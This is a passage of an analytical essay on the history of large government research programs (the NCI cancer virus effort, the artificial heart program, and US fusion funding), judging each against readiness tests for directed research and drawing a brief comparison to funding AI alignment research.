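In 1997 Bailar and Gornik forecast that the decline would probably grow substantially. They expected this to come from better prevention, earlier detection and especially the drop in smoking that had already occurred. They thought new treatments had done disappointingly little to lower death rates. The society's researchers give treatment more credit, but both groups rank the drop in smoking first among the causes, so the search for a cure contributed little to a good part of the decline.

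### Premature, or a success by another route?

Judged by its own goal, the war was premature. Scientists had not found a general cure by 1976 and still have not. The first drugs that target a cancer's specific genetic fault reached patients about thirty years after the act was signed. In *Moonshot Science*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) compared the effort with large programs that succeeded and reached much the same explanation as Spiegelman, which was that the successful programs began with the basic science already understood.

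Defenders of the war point to discoveries from the virus laboratories. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues found that the cells of healthy birds contain a close relative of the gene that the chicken virus of 1911 uses to cause tumors. The virus had evidently picked up the gene from a chicken. Huebner and Todaro had been right that the cancer gene was in normal cells, but it was the animal's own gene and not an ancient virus's.

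This gave researchers the beginnings of the theory they had lacked. Cells need such genes to control their growth, but damage to one, from cigarette smoke for instance, can start a cancer without any virus. Vogt (2026), in *Cancer Genes*, describes how several of the oncogenes researchers then found became targets for successful drugs. The virus work also taught scientists how to handle retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. By 1982 even Watson was complaining about the "unfair public misconception" that the virus program had been a failure (quoted in Baker).

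The program was much less successful at its official task. Its most ambitious scientists concentrated on retroviruses, but the papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer and the hepatitis B virus, which causes liver cancer, belong to other families. Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany identified the main papillomaviruses in cervical tumors in 1983, after the program had closed.

Scheffler argues that the NCI made discoveries possible that would otherwise have come much later. Abir-Am (2020), reviewing his book in *Robin W. Scheffler, A Contagious Cause*, is not fully convinced. She thinks his case depends mostly on oncogenes, and that he asserts the benefits for AIDS research and the Human Genome Project without working them out. She also notes that the money came at the expense of other approaches, such as better clinical treatment and research on environmental causes. Almost any large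 research budget will produce something valuable in fifteen years, so we can't tell from a list of discoveries whether directing the money was a good idea.

### What the money might have done without direction

The program's $42 million for 1972 would have paid for about 700 more grants the size of the average NIH virology grant, an increase of a third. Some of Wade's sources thought that would have been better for science. One claimed that grants could have produced everything the contracts did at a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Huebner said the program made discovery 10 to 20 times faster. Neither estimate is very reliable, because Huebner was defending his own budget and the critics, almost all of whom spoke anonymously, were competing for the same money.

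Individual discoveries are better evidence. The most important advance in the field at the time was the 1970 discovery of reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy their genes into DNA. Howard Temin and David Baltimore found it separately, and neither had money from the program. Paul Berg, whose experiments with a monkey virus helped create genetic engineering, first proposed that work in a grant application to a charity, the American Cancer Society, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Independent scientists could clearly choose good questions about tumor viruses.

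But Baltimore did get his virus from the program. After his discovery, the NCI supplied other laboratories with $4.5 million worth of virus so they could study the enzyme. One of Huebner's projects needed a viral protein that cost about $1 million per gram, and even critics of the program doubted that a grant panel would have paid for it. Central planning seems to have worked well for providing supplies that every laboratory needed, but badly for deciding which ideas about cancer to pursue.

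Congress was paying for a cure and might not have approved anything like $1.59 billion for 700 virologists to study whatever interested them, so the alternative to the war on cancer may have been a smaller research budget. But not all of the money was new. In 1974 the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria charged that the cancer program was being funded at the expense of basic research, and members of the NCI's own advisory board at least partly agreed, according to The Cancer Letter.

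### Cancer research and the four tests

Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and in 1971 some were much more ready for a directed effort than others. The table applies the four tests to the virus program's goal and to two other goals a planner could have chosen that year.

| Test | A vaccine against human cancer viruses | A cure for childhood leukemia | Fewer deaths from lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
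| Causal theory | Fail: scientists disagreed about whether such viruses existed. | Fail: doctors did not know what caused the disease. | Mostly pass: smoking was the main cause, though nobody knew exactly how it worked. |
| Ground-truth signal | Fail: researchers had no accepted way to confirm a candidate virus. | Pass: doctors could see remissions within weeks and count survivors within a few years. | Partial: surveys could track smoking every year, but deaths would take decades to respond. |
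| Technical core | Partial: scientists could make vaccines, but had no virus to make one from. | Pass: drug combinations already worked for some children. | Partial: governments could tax cigarettes and restrict advertising, but doctors had few good ways to help smokers quit. |
| Divisible goal | Partial: laboratories could share out the production of supplies, but the later steps depended on a discovery. | Pass: many hospitals could take part in the same trial. | Pass: tax, advertising and health education could proceed separately. |

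Treatment for childhood leukemia improved without a causal theory because doctors could try a new combination of drugs and soon see whether more children lived. Lasker was wrong to generalize from this success, because for most adult cancers in 1971, doctors had no treatment that worked well enough to refine in the same way.

A dispute at the NCI in 1978 also suggests that scientists can ask for too much theory. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, wanted a vaccine because evidence was growing that the virus was linked to liver cancer. Baltimore objected that nobody understood how the infection led to cancer. Blumberg answered that people develop vaccines all the time without such knowledge. As Scheffler tells it, Baltimore ended the argument by saying that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not fulfill the institute's duty to deal with cancer in the United States.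 The hepatitis B vaccine has since become one of the most effective ways to prevent cancer anywhere.

Lung cancer was the largest opportunity, but the war's leaders gave it little attention. In November 1973 the NCI's advisory board passed a resolution that named cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of the disease and asked for publicity. Four months later The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution. In 1975 the institute proposed to spend just 7.4% of its funds on cancer control, which included prevention. Prevention needed research too, and even in 1997 Bailar and Gornik wrote that doctors had to learn more about how to help smokers quit. But planners already knew the cause and could have measured progress each year by counting smokers.

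## The artificial heart: an unsolved scientific problem treated as engineering

In 1964, the year the NCI began its search for human cancer viruses, another part of the NIH set out to build an artificial heart. The heart project seemed much more likely to succeed, because the heart is a pump and engineers knew how to build pumps, while nobody knew what caused most cancers.

Michael DeBakey, a heart surgeon in Houston, had lobbied for the program. *The Artificial Heart* (Lubeck and Bunker, 1982), a study for Congress, reports that he and other researchers expected a working device in three to ten years. Congress provided $581,000 for the first year, and the National Heart Institute hired six companies to analyze what the device would need. The institute's advisers judged the problems "largely engineering in nature" and recommended the methods of the space program, according to the Institute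 of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart Program*, part of a 1991 independent evaluation.

The planners wanted to test a total artificial heart in a person by Valentine's Day 1970, according to Caplan and Zink's *Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices*. Companies would compete to develop the parts by the end of 1967, and the winner would build complete prototypes by the fall of 1969. The National Library of Medicine's *Directing the Artificial Heart Program at NIH, 1972-1974* adds that the plan called for mass-production specifications by 1970.

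### Why it looked like engineering

The advisers had some reason to be optimistic. Surgeons used heart-lung machines to keep patients alive during operations, and they had successfully implanted pacemakers and artificial heart valves. Dialysis machines did the work of failed kidneys. But a heart-lung machine began to damage the blood within hours, and a dialysis machine stayed outside the body. Nobody had built a device that could keep pumping all of a person's blood for years.

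The space program's engineers divided a spacecraft into systems, specified how they had to fit together and had contractors develop them in parallel. The heart institute did the same with the pump, its lining, its controls and its power supply. Lubeck and Bunker point out that this approach assumed the necessary basic knowledge already existed. But nobody yet knew how to line a pump so that blood would not clot in it, how to keep infection out or how to power the device from inside the body.

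Blood tends to clot on foreign surfaces, and a clot that breaks loose can cause a stroke. The lining of an artificial heart must prevent clots and bend tens of millions of times a year without cracking. In 1969 a task force appointed by the institute called the lack of a suitable material the program's most serious technical problem. In 1991 designers were still using a polyurethane from the 1960s, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Total Artificial Hearts*.

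The task force also knew of no way to run a wire or an air hose through a patient's skin without risking a fatal infection. Putting the power source inside the body would have avoided this, but nobody had one that was small enough and lasted long enough. Batteries of the time needed recharging several times a day and replacing every two years, as McKellar (2013) explains in *Negotiating Risk*.

The heart institute and the Atomic Energy Commission therefore both tried plutonium, whose heat would drive a tiny engine. They could not agree on a joint design, so they ran rival projects. In 1972 the institute's researchers put a plutonium-powered pump in a calf. The calf lived for eight hours, and the institute announced "substantial progress". The head of the commission's project called this "the greatest piece of technology charlatanism" he had seen in a long time (McKellar, 2016, *Atomic hearts*).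 All 15 of the institute's calves died within hours, and the commission never tested its own complete device in an animal. A public panel also objected to the radiation, and both projects had ended by 1977.

These problems were also hard to separate. An implanted power source would remove the hoses that let in infection, but it would take up space and give off heat that could damage the surrounding tissue. Clarence Dennis, a surgeon who took over the program in 1972, found that contractors had designed implants with little thought for their size, weight or heat. Competition for contracts discouraged them from sharing results. He had six to eight staff to supervise more than 100 contracts. They had renewed expensive contracts after token reviews while ending cheaper ones that explored essential physiology.

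Dennis concluded that systems engineering works well once scientists have established the basic knowledge. He called contracts with fixed goals "an extravagant and unproductive way" to pay for the missing science. The technical record supports his conclusion, though he may have been harsh, since he was describing his predecessors' mistakes and resigned in frustration in 1974.

### Shannon's objection

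The director of the NIH, James Shannon, had made a similar argument in an October 1966 memorandum to his superiors. He supported the program in public but thought a full-scale effort premature, because he did not think doctors could yet replace the whole heart with a machine. He also warned that concentrating money and effort on this goal would curtail the development of other ways to reduce illness and death from severe heart disease.

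Either point could have been right without the other. An impossible goal does little harm if a sponsor spends little on it, and a feasible device can be a poor use of money if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

Shannon kept the program, but in 1967 he persuaded Congress that it could manage with less than the $10 million a year it was receiving. He renamed it the Artificial Heart-Myocardial Infarction Program, after the medical term for a heart attack, so that some of the money could go to other research on heart disease. He put $8.5 million into research contracts, including $2.9 million for work on power sources.

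The National Library of Medicine lists this change among the reasons the program struggled, because it left less money for engineering. It was probably not the main reason. Funding had grown from about $500,000 to $8 million in three years, and researchers would not have learned how to stop blood from clotting by building more prototypes.

Heart transplantation soon illustrated Shannon's second point. In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, opening up an alternative that the planners of 1964 had not counted on. Most early patients died quickly, but better drugs against rejection later made transplantation the standard treatment for those who could get a donor heart. American surgeons now perform about 4,500 heart transplants a year.

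It is harder to say whether the artificial heart held back other research, but it probably did not crowd out much, partly because Shannon had kept the program small. In 1990, all federal research on mechanical hearts and heart pumps cost $15.5 million, or 2.7% of what the institute spent on heart and vascular disease. But *Obstacles to Developing and Using Technology* (Maxwell, Blumenthal and Sapolsky, 1986) describes critics who thought that even a perfect device would take away too many other opportunities to improve health.

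### The total heart in patients

In April 1969, ten months before the Valentine's Day deadline, the Houston surgeon Denton Cooley implanted a total artificial heart in Haskell Karp, who could not survive without a heart-lung machine. Engineers had developed the device in DeBakey's laboratory, where the longest-surviving test animal had lived about 24 hours (Bagley, 2026, *With "Real Momentum," Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter*). A large bedside console drove it with compressed air. The artificial heart kept Karp alive for 64 hours but destroyed his red blood cells, and his kidneys failed. He then received a donor heart and died 32 hours later.

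Caplan and Zink count the 1970 goal as missed because most of Cooley's device, including the power source, was outside the body. But taken literally, the goal of testing a heart in a human being is weak, because a surgeon can meet it with a device that doesn't work.

In December 1982, Barney Clark, a retired dentist, became the first patient to receive an artificial heart as a permanent replacement. William DeVries of the University of Utah implanted the Jarvik-7, which ran on compressed air through hoses in the patient's body. Its inventors had set up a company to raise private money for it. Clark lived for 112 days, needed three more operations and asked doctors more than once to turn the machine off. The Utah team called the experiment a success. A later patient, William Schroeder, lived for 620 days but had four strokes, the last of which killed him.

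Surgeons then used the Jarvik-7 temporarily, to keep patients alive until a donor heart became available. By April 1989 they had done this with 92 patients, of whom 63 received transplants and 35 survived. Many of the 35 would probably have died without the machine, but these figures include no comparison group. Caplan and Zink also report the objection that when donor hearts are scarce, a temporary device may change who gets a transplant without increasing the total number. By this argument, some of the 63 hearts would have gone to other patients if the device had not been used.

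### Pumps that help the heart

The program's practical product was the ventricular assist device, a pump that helps the patient's heart instead of replacing it. Most versions support the left ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the body. Early implanted models usually sat in the abdomen, drew blood from the ventricle through a tube and pumped it into the aorta, the main artery.

The left ventricle does most of the heart's work and is the chamber mainly affected in most kinds of heart failure. An assist pump can therefore help many patients without doing everything a heart does, and its designers don't have to balance the flow to the lungs with the flow to the rest of the body. Researchers could also begin with patients who needed help for only a few days after surgery, and attempt longer periods as the pumps improved.

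The institute adopted this approach gradually. The 1969 task force called assist devices promising, and by 1974 they were the program's main concern. Human trials of temporary pumps began the next year. In 1978 surgeons first used such pumps to keep patients alive until a transplant. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an assist pump called the HeartMate in 1994, and by 1999 surgeons worldwide had used assist devices in more than 6,000 patients.

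These pumps still caused bleeding, infections and strokes, and their moving parts wore out. Later designers stopped imitating the heartbeat and used a rapidly spinning rotor to push blood in a continuous stream, without the valves and flexible membranes that had tended to fail. Tens of thousands of people have received rotor pumps, and some have lived with a single pump for more than a decade.

### The 1988 reversal

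In January 1988, with implantable assist devices nearly ready for human trials, the heart institute awarded four groups more than $22 million over five years to develop a fully implantable total heart. In May its director, Claude Lenfant, announced he would stop the funding in the fall. He said he could not afford both the total heart and the assist-device trials. DeVries's published accounts of his patients had also influenced him. The institute expected work on assist devices to help the total heart later, because the two shared many technical barriers, according to the Institute of Medicine's *History and Methods of This Evaluation*.

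The contractors lobbied in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lobbying Blitz Seen Behind Restoring of Funds for Artificial Heart Research*. They first won the support of the institute's advisory council, which called their work "technically feasible, clinically important and timely" and asked for more money. One council member, the surgeon O. H. Frazier, belonged to one of the four groups.

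Two senators then took up the cause. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts chaired the committee that authorized the NIH, and Orrin Hatch of Utah was its senior Republican. Each had one of the contractors in his state. With Kennedy's backing, Hatch drafted an amendment that would have required the NIH to fulfill existing contracts before starting new programs and barred it from cutting any program by more than 10%. Hatch said that Lenfant then called his office and offered to restore the money if the senators dropped the amendment. Asked about the episode, Hatch said he had "absolutely no qualms", because Congress funds such programs and does not expect officials "to second-guess the whole thing".

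The contractors had a reasonable complaint. Lenfant had canceled five-year contracts within months of awarding them, and Senate staff found that his budget was about to rise by $75 million. Also, a device that assists only the left ventricle cannot help every patient whose heart is failing on both sides. But the threatened law would have made it harder for every part of the NIH to abandon a failing project. Two senators with contractors in their states overruled the directing office when it tried to end a line of work.

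The outside evaluation that followed was less critical of the program than Lenfant had been. The Institute of Medicine's *Executive Summary* estimated that a total heart would cost $105,000 for each additional year of life in good health, compared with $32,000 for a transplant. The Institute's committee still recommended funding both kinds of device for another two or three years, because the total heart cost relatively little to develop and a delay might lead to deaths. Political protection was also limited. In the next round of contracts, the heart institute kept three of the four teams and dropped Utah's, according to The Gray Sheet's *Artificial heart research*.

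### Does the later product vindicate the program?

The only total artificial heart with US approval, the SynCardia, is still a temporary device, according to Bagley. The FDA approved this descendant of the Jarvik-7 in 2004, and nearly 2,000 patients have received it or an earlier version. In a ten-year study, 79% of patients with the device survived until a transplant, compared with 46% of a control group. But the SynCardia still depends on air hoses that pass through the chest wall, and patients typically use it for months.

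BiVACOR's newer total artificial heart has a single spinning rotor suspended by magnets. The rotor touches nothing, so it should not wear out. The first five American patients all lived to receive a transplant. One Australian lived with the device for more than 100 days, but two others died of bleeding in the brain, which independent reviewers blamed on their treatment rather than the device. BiVACOR's chief medical officer hopes the device will eventually outperform transplants. Nobody has yet shown that it can work for years in a patient, and it still needs a power line through the skin.

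Loose terminology can make the record look better than it is. For example, People's Daily Online's *Chinese-developed artificial heart advances into global markets* (2026) calls the BrioVAD, an assist pump, an "artificial heart". The 1964 goal was a permanent replacement that fits entirely inside the body, and 62 years later no such device is in routine use.

The best defense of the program is that it helped produce the assist pumps. An expert panel that reviewed the work for the heart institute thought the pumps would probably not exist without government support (Willman 1999, *Expert Panel Review of the NHLBI Total Artificial Heart (TAH) Program*). The panel listed the four most common longer-term pumps of the time, and all four were developed with the institute's help. The federal government spent $264.4 million on mechanical hearts and pumps between 1964 and 1989, far less than the NCI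 spent on cancer viruses, and few private investors would have waited that long for a return.

This is a good argument for funding heart-pump research, but a poor one for the 1964 plan. In August 1966, two months before Shannon's memorandum, surgeons used an assist pump on a woman whose heart could not resume pumping on its own after an operation, and within ten days she no longer needed it. That year, the companies the institute had hired recommended developing temporary and partial devices as well as total hearts. A planner choosing the device closest to working would have started with the assist pump.

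The program could at least correct its course, because its failures were obvious. When a calf died or a pump filled with clots, engineers and doctors could agree that the device had failed, whereas the cancer virus laboratories had no accepted way to check a discovery. Lenfant also seems to have been right that assist pumps should come before a total heart. BiVACOR's rotor developed from the same line as the continuous-flow assist pumps, and surgeons began to consider replacing the whole heart with such pumps after seeing them support one side of it for years.

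## Fusion energy: a date without the budget, and a narrowing to one design

The American fusion program also had a target date and missed it. But Congress never provided the money the planners had said they would need, so people still disagree about whether the program was premature or only underfunded.

Fusion combines light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at very high speed, so the fuel has to be extremely hot. At such temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons.

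According to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by Congress's audit office, the plasma must reach about 100 million degrees Celsius, with some 300 trillion particles per cubic centimeter, and hold that temperature and density for at least a second. By 1983 researchers had come close to the necessary temperature in some experiments and to the necessary density and duration in others, but had not managed all three at once.

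Physicists measure success by the gain, the fusion power produced divided by the power that heats the plasma. A gain of 1 is called breakeven. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, says that a working power plant would need a gain of more than 10. One reason is that the gain leaves out the electricity that runs the magnets and pumps.

No solid container can hold such a hot plasma, so most researchers use magnetic fields. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets and an electric current through the plasma keep the plasma away from the walls. Soviet physicists developed it, and their results in the late 1960s were so much better than anyone else's that laboratories around the world began building tokamaks. The main American rival was the magnetic mirror, a long tube with strong magnets at each end that reflect escaping particles. In a third approach,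 powerful lasers crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart.

### The 1976 plan and the 1980 act

The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which soon became part of the Energy Department, set out a path to a demonstration power plant in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Others would decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so ERDA described five levels of funding and estimated a separate date for the plant under each.

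| Level | Pace of work | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 until the plant opens (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research to improve basic understanding | Perhaps never | No estimate |
| II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for funds | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive, with new projects starting when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated, with many problems tackled in parallel | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
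| V | Maximum effort, with all reasonable requests met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The slower level II plan would have cost more in total than level IV because the government would have had to run the laboratories for 12 more years.

The staff worked out level III in the most detail. The government would build increasingly large machines, and reviewers would rate the physics and engineering of each design before the next big step, starting with tokamaks in 1979. If that review led to a decision to wait for more results, the demonstration plant could slip to 2004. The plan set aside $2.6 billion for building tokamaks, including the demonstration plant, and $2 billion for building machines of competing designs.

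The administration chose a slower pace and told Congress in 1976 to expect a plant between 2005 and 2010. The congressional committee in charge of atomic energy called this delay "unacceptable" and added money.

Four years later Congress put a date into law. The first bill, from Representative Mike McCormack of Washington, would have required a large engineering test facility by 1987. The Energy Department objected that this was unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). The final version, a compromise with a Senate bill, called for a more modest machine by 1990, which the department considered reasonable.

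The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* also set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century", although the plant did not have to compete with other power stations on price. Congress declared in the act that funds "rather than technical barriers" limited progress, and that the program's budget would have to double within seven years. But the act authorized money only for fiscal 1981, so later Congresses could keep the goal without funding it.

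### The case that the money never came

Funding fell short almost at once. In April 1983, GAO reported that the program had received $466 million for fiscal 1983, 24% less than the $616 million envisioned in the act. By then the Energy Department had given up both the 1990 machine and the demonstration plant. It planned to build a single test reactor of intermediate size and leave the rest to industry, although industry representatives said companies would not invest heavily until they had seen a working prototype. For 1988, Congress appropriated $335 million of the $788 million envisioned in the act.

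The gap looks larger still beside the 1976 plan. The table converts actual appropriations to 1978 dollars, using the inflation figures in Rowberg's history.

| Fiscal year | Level III (plant in 1998) | Level II (plant about 2005) | Actual appropriation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $303 million | $325 million |
| 1983 | $715 million | $389 million | $314 million |
| 1988 | $879 million | $572 million | $190 million |
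| 1993 | $899 million | $663 million | $161 million |
| 1998 | $654 million | $683 million | $99 million |
| Total, 1978–1998 | $15.5 billion | $10.9 billion | $4.5 billion |

Actual spending fell below level II in 1980 and stayed there. In effect the country chose level I, the pace at which ERDA had warned that a practical fusion plant might never be built.

Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee that drew up the 1976 plan, writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the energy crisis was ending as President Carter signed the act, and that the government never carried the act out. After the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, the United States built none of the larger machines that were supposed to lead to a power plant. It designed a successor, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, and then canceled it. Dean thinks this machine would probably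 have achieved ignition, the point at which fusion keeps the plasma hot without outside heating, by the time he wrote. He is defending his own plan and runs an association that promotes fusion, but the budget figures support his account.

### The case that the science was not ready

*An interpretive overview of the United States Magnetic Fusion Program*, an article written soon after the act from within the Energy Department, which ran the program, argued that by the early 1970s the field had matured enough for "a systematic assault" on the problem.

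TFTR is a good test of that opinion because Congress did pay for it. The 1976 plan scheduled it for mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in December 1982. The department then expected it to break even in 1986, but that year it reached conditions equivalent to about a quarter of breakeven. When researchers used deuterium and tritium in 1993 and 1994, they put in about 40 megawatts of heat and got 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, again about a quarter of breakeven.

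Budget cuts had delayed the experiments with tritium, but they don't explain why the plasma lost heat faster than the designers had hoped. The 1976 planners knew about this risk. Theory predicted that heat would escape differently above a certain temperature, and the planners needed the next machines to find out how. Around 1980, physicists discovered that a tokamak holds its heat less well the more strongly they heat it. They later found ways to reduce the problem, but nobody could have allowed for it properly in a 1976 schedule.

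The estimates had also been slipping before money became scarce. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission aimed to show within about ten years that fusion was feasible. In 1974 it moved the demonstration plant from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, while the budget was growing rapidly.

The two explanations are not fully independent either, because slow progress caused some of the shortage of money that people now blame for it. Congress lost interest in fusion partly because oil became cheaper, but also because practical fusion power seemed to be getting further off. In 1984 members of the House were dismayed when the Energy Department told them it was 40 to 50 years away. Rowberg thinks the realization that a commercial plant would take at least several decades was a turning point, after which Congress pushed the program towards basic science and cut its budget.

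### What evidence could settle it

No country has spent as much on fusion as level III required, so we lack the best evidence of whether that funding would have produced a plant on time. By 1986 Europe and Japan each matched or exceeded the American effort and had more stable budgets, and they have no fusion plant either. This counts a little against the idea that Washington's cuts were the whole problem. But neither spent anything like a billion dollars a year in 1978 money, so their record isn't evidence of what full funding would have achieved.

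The next best evidence is whether money could have removed the obstacles that remained. It mostly could have for materials. The walls of a fusion reactor must withstand intense neutron bombardment, and in the early 1980s the department stopped building the facility that would have tested candidate materials. Its research director told GAO that the facility could have done the work in three to five years, while the smaller one still in use would need between 500 and 2,000 years. The answer is less clear for plasma behavior, because researchers had to see what one machine did before they could design the next. More money would have let them build the next machine sooner, but they would still have had to wait for the results.

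The lack of funding is enough to explain why there was no plant in 2000, since nobody built the machines that had to come before it. But the full budget might not have produced one either. Rowberg writes that with funding, researchers might have proved that fusion was feasible and "possibly" had a plant running on the dates in the 1976 plan. The proof of feasibility is much easier to believe than the plant, which also depended on engineering that nobody had tried, such as breeding tritium inside the reactor and maintaining radioactive machinery by remote control.

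Fusion is weaker evidence against mission programs than people often assume. The country announced a mission program's goal but did not provide the budget, so we can't tell from the missed date whether the full program would have worked.

### How the program narrowed to the tokamak

A shortage of money also reduced the number of designs. In the early 1960s, before the tokamak's success, Congress twice told the Atomic Energy Commission to choose among the five designs it was studying, to make better use of a limited budget. The commission refused because it thought the choice was premature.

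Growing budgets in the 1970s allowed the program to expand research on designs other than the tokamak, though some critics already worried that it favored the tokamak too much. In 1978 outside reviewers endorsed a "two-horse race" between tokamaks and mirrors. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began building a mirror machine comparable in size to TFTR.

Funding then became tighter. In its 1983 budget request, the department asked for $171 million for tokamaks and $98 million for mirrors. Construction at Livermore fell behind, and GAO warned that the department might be committing to the tokamak before properly assessing the alternatives. Livermore finished its $330 million mirror machine in 1986, but the department mothballed it almost immediately because it could not afford to operate both that machine and TFTR, so nobody ever used it for a fusion experiment.

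The fusion budget fell 38% in real terms between 1984 and 1987, according to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion* (1986). The panel called the decision about the mirror "difficult, though necessary" and endorsed the program's direction. The full board was more worried, and warned in its cover letter that an international agreement to build a large tokamak could cause "a premature focusing" on that design and delay a more attractive reactor if the tokamak turned out not to be the best choice. It wanted engineers from industry to compare the designs before any such commitment.

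In 1990 the department also stopped work on a $75 million machine of another type, the reversed field pinch, when it was three-quarters complete. The same year, builders finished a $14 million device to test the field-reversed configuration, in which the plasma's own currents provide much of the confinement. Its first tests were encouraging, but there was no money for the main experiments.

In its budget request for 1993, the department acknowledged that "fiscal constraints" had forced it "to prematurely narrow its focus to the tokamak concept". The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Fusion Energy Program* (1995), a study for Congress, also concluded that the reasons for this narrowing were mainly budgetary. In the department's request for 1995, 88% of the money was for two planned tokamaks and TFTR.

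The defense of these choices is that the tokamak was the best design anyone had tested. No other magnetic machine had matched its temperatures, densities and confinement times. Smaller mirror experiments had struggled to meet their targets, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that only one other magnetic design, the stellarator, was ready for a large experiment. It is a close relative of the tokamak that uses twisted magnets instead of a current in the plasma. If a program can afford only one large machine, it makes sense to build the type that has worked best so far.

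This is a good reason not to have built a large machine of every type, but it doesn't justify abandoning the small experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the program could resume and expand work on existing reversed field pinch and field-reversed devices for less than $5 million, out of a budget of $373 million. A theoretical study of many designs would have cost less than 1% of the budget. The shortage of money forced managers to cut something, and Dean says they cut the other approaches to keep the tokamak program, their largest project, vigorous.

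A shrinking budget did much to narrow fusion research to one design, whereas some opponents of a large alignment program fear that abundant money would narrow alignment research to one approach. Under level III, the government would have built several large fusion machines of competing designs before choosing one for the plant.

### Progress since then

Fusion experiments have improved greatly since the early 1970s, when researchers produced a tenth of a watt of fusion power for a hundredth of a second. TFTR's 10.7 megawatts was about 100 million times as much power. In 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), a larger tokamak in England, reached 16 megawatts and a gain of about 0.6. JET never broke even, but in its last experiments, in 2023, it released 69 megajoules of fusion energy in a single pulse of about five seconds.

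ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. In 1995 its planners hoped to start it in 2005. The United States left the project in 1998 and rejoined in 2003. Under the schedule ITER's managers announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Some of the delay came from the partners' slow decisions about where to build it and who would pay, and some from faulty parts, including large sections of the chamber that did not fit together. ITER has had a lot of money, so its delays are some evidence that the engineering would have been slow even with a full budget.

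Laser fusion passed breakeven first, by a different measure. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility at Livermore put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. By 2025 it had reached 8.6 megajoules, about four times the energy of the laser light. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot and can fire only a few times a day. The nuclear weapons program funded the facility for weapons research, so laser fusion survived the cuts that ended other alternatives to the tokamak.

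Private investors had put almost $10 billion into more than 50 fusion companies by the middle of 2025. The best funded, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a compact tokamak in Massachusetts that it expects to reach energy breakeven. The machine relies on a new kind of magnet made from a class of superconductors that physicists discovered in 1986, so no government could have built it on the schedule of the 1976 plan.

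Other companies are trying the designs that the government dropped. Helion and TAE Technologies both use versions of the field-reversed configuration, for which the Energy Department could not find a few million dollars in 1990. Their interest suggests that researchers lost years in finding out whether the design works, though it does not prove that it will. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028, but no fusion machine of any type has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

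### Why researchers could agree about progress

Unlike the cancer virus laboratories, fusion researchers have been able to measure how close they are to their goal since the field's early days. Each fusion of deuterium and tritium releases a neutron, so physicists can count neutrons to calculate a machine's fusion power. They can also measure the plasma's temperature, its density and how long it holds its energy (the confinement time), and they have long known roughly what values a reactor needs. ERDA's planners used the product of density and confinement time to compare designs, and could say that deuterium and tritium required at most a tenth of the value that any other fuel did.

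Rivals could also check each other's results. When Soviet physicists announced their tokamak temperatures, many Western scientists doubted the figures. In 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the plasma and confirmed them. Laboratories that had spent years on other designs then switched to tokamaks within months.

This ground-truth signal has limits. Researchers often report what a pure deuterium plasma would have produced if it had contained tritium. These "equivalent" figures depend on a calculation. The gain also doesn't measure what a power plant would cost or how often its walls would need replacing.

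The signal may even have contributed to the narrowing, because it showed which design was ahead at the time, and a manager with a shrinking budget could easily assume that design would stay ahead. The Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that a design's level of development "may not be closely related" to its long-term potential. Tokamaks had received far more money and attention than most of their rivals, so their lead may have come partly from the funding.

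## Programs that succeeded and what was known when they began

The cancer, heart and fusion programs all missed their goals, but that doesn't prove that readiness matters. Perhaps most ambitious programs begin when little is known, and a few succeed by luck. To find out, we have to apply the same four tests to programs that succeeded.

Casadevall and Fang's explanation, that the basic science already existed, fits the Moon landing well, but the other successful programs started with larger gaps in what was known.

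### The Manhattan Project

Physicists had the central idea for the atomic bomb more than three years before the Manhattan Project began. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had worked out the basic theory. By April 1939 a team in Paris had shown that each split releases enough neutrons to split more atoms, so a chain reaction was possible.

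When General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, nobody had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction or proven a way to make the explosive material. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Scientists had thought of seven ways to separate it but had not shown that any of them would work on an industrial scale. The alternative was plutonium, which researchers had first isolated in 1941 and had only in microscopic amounts.

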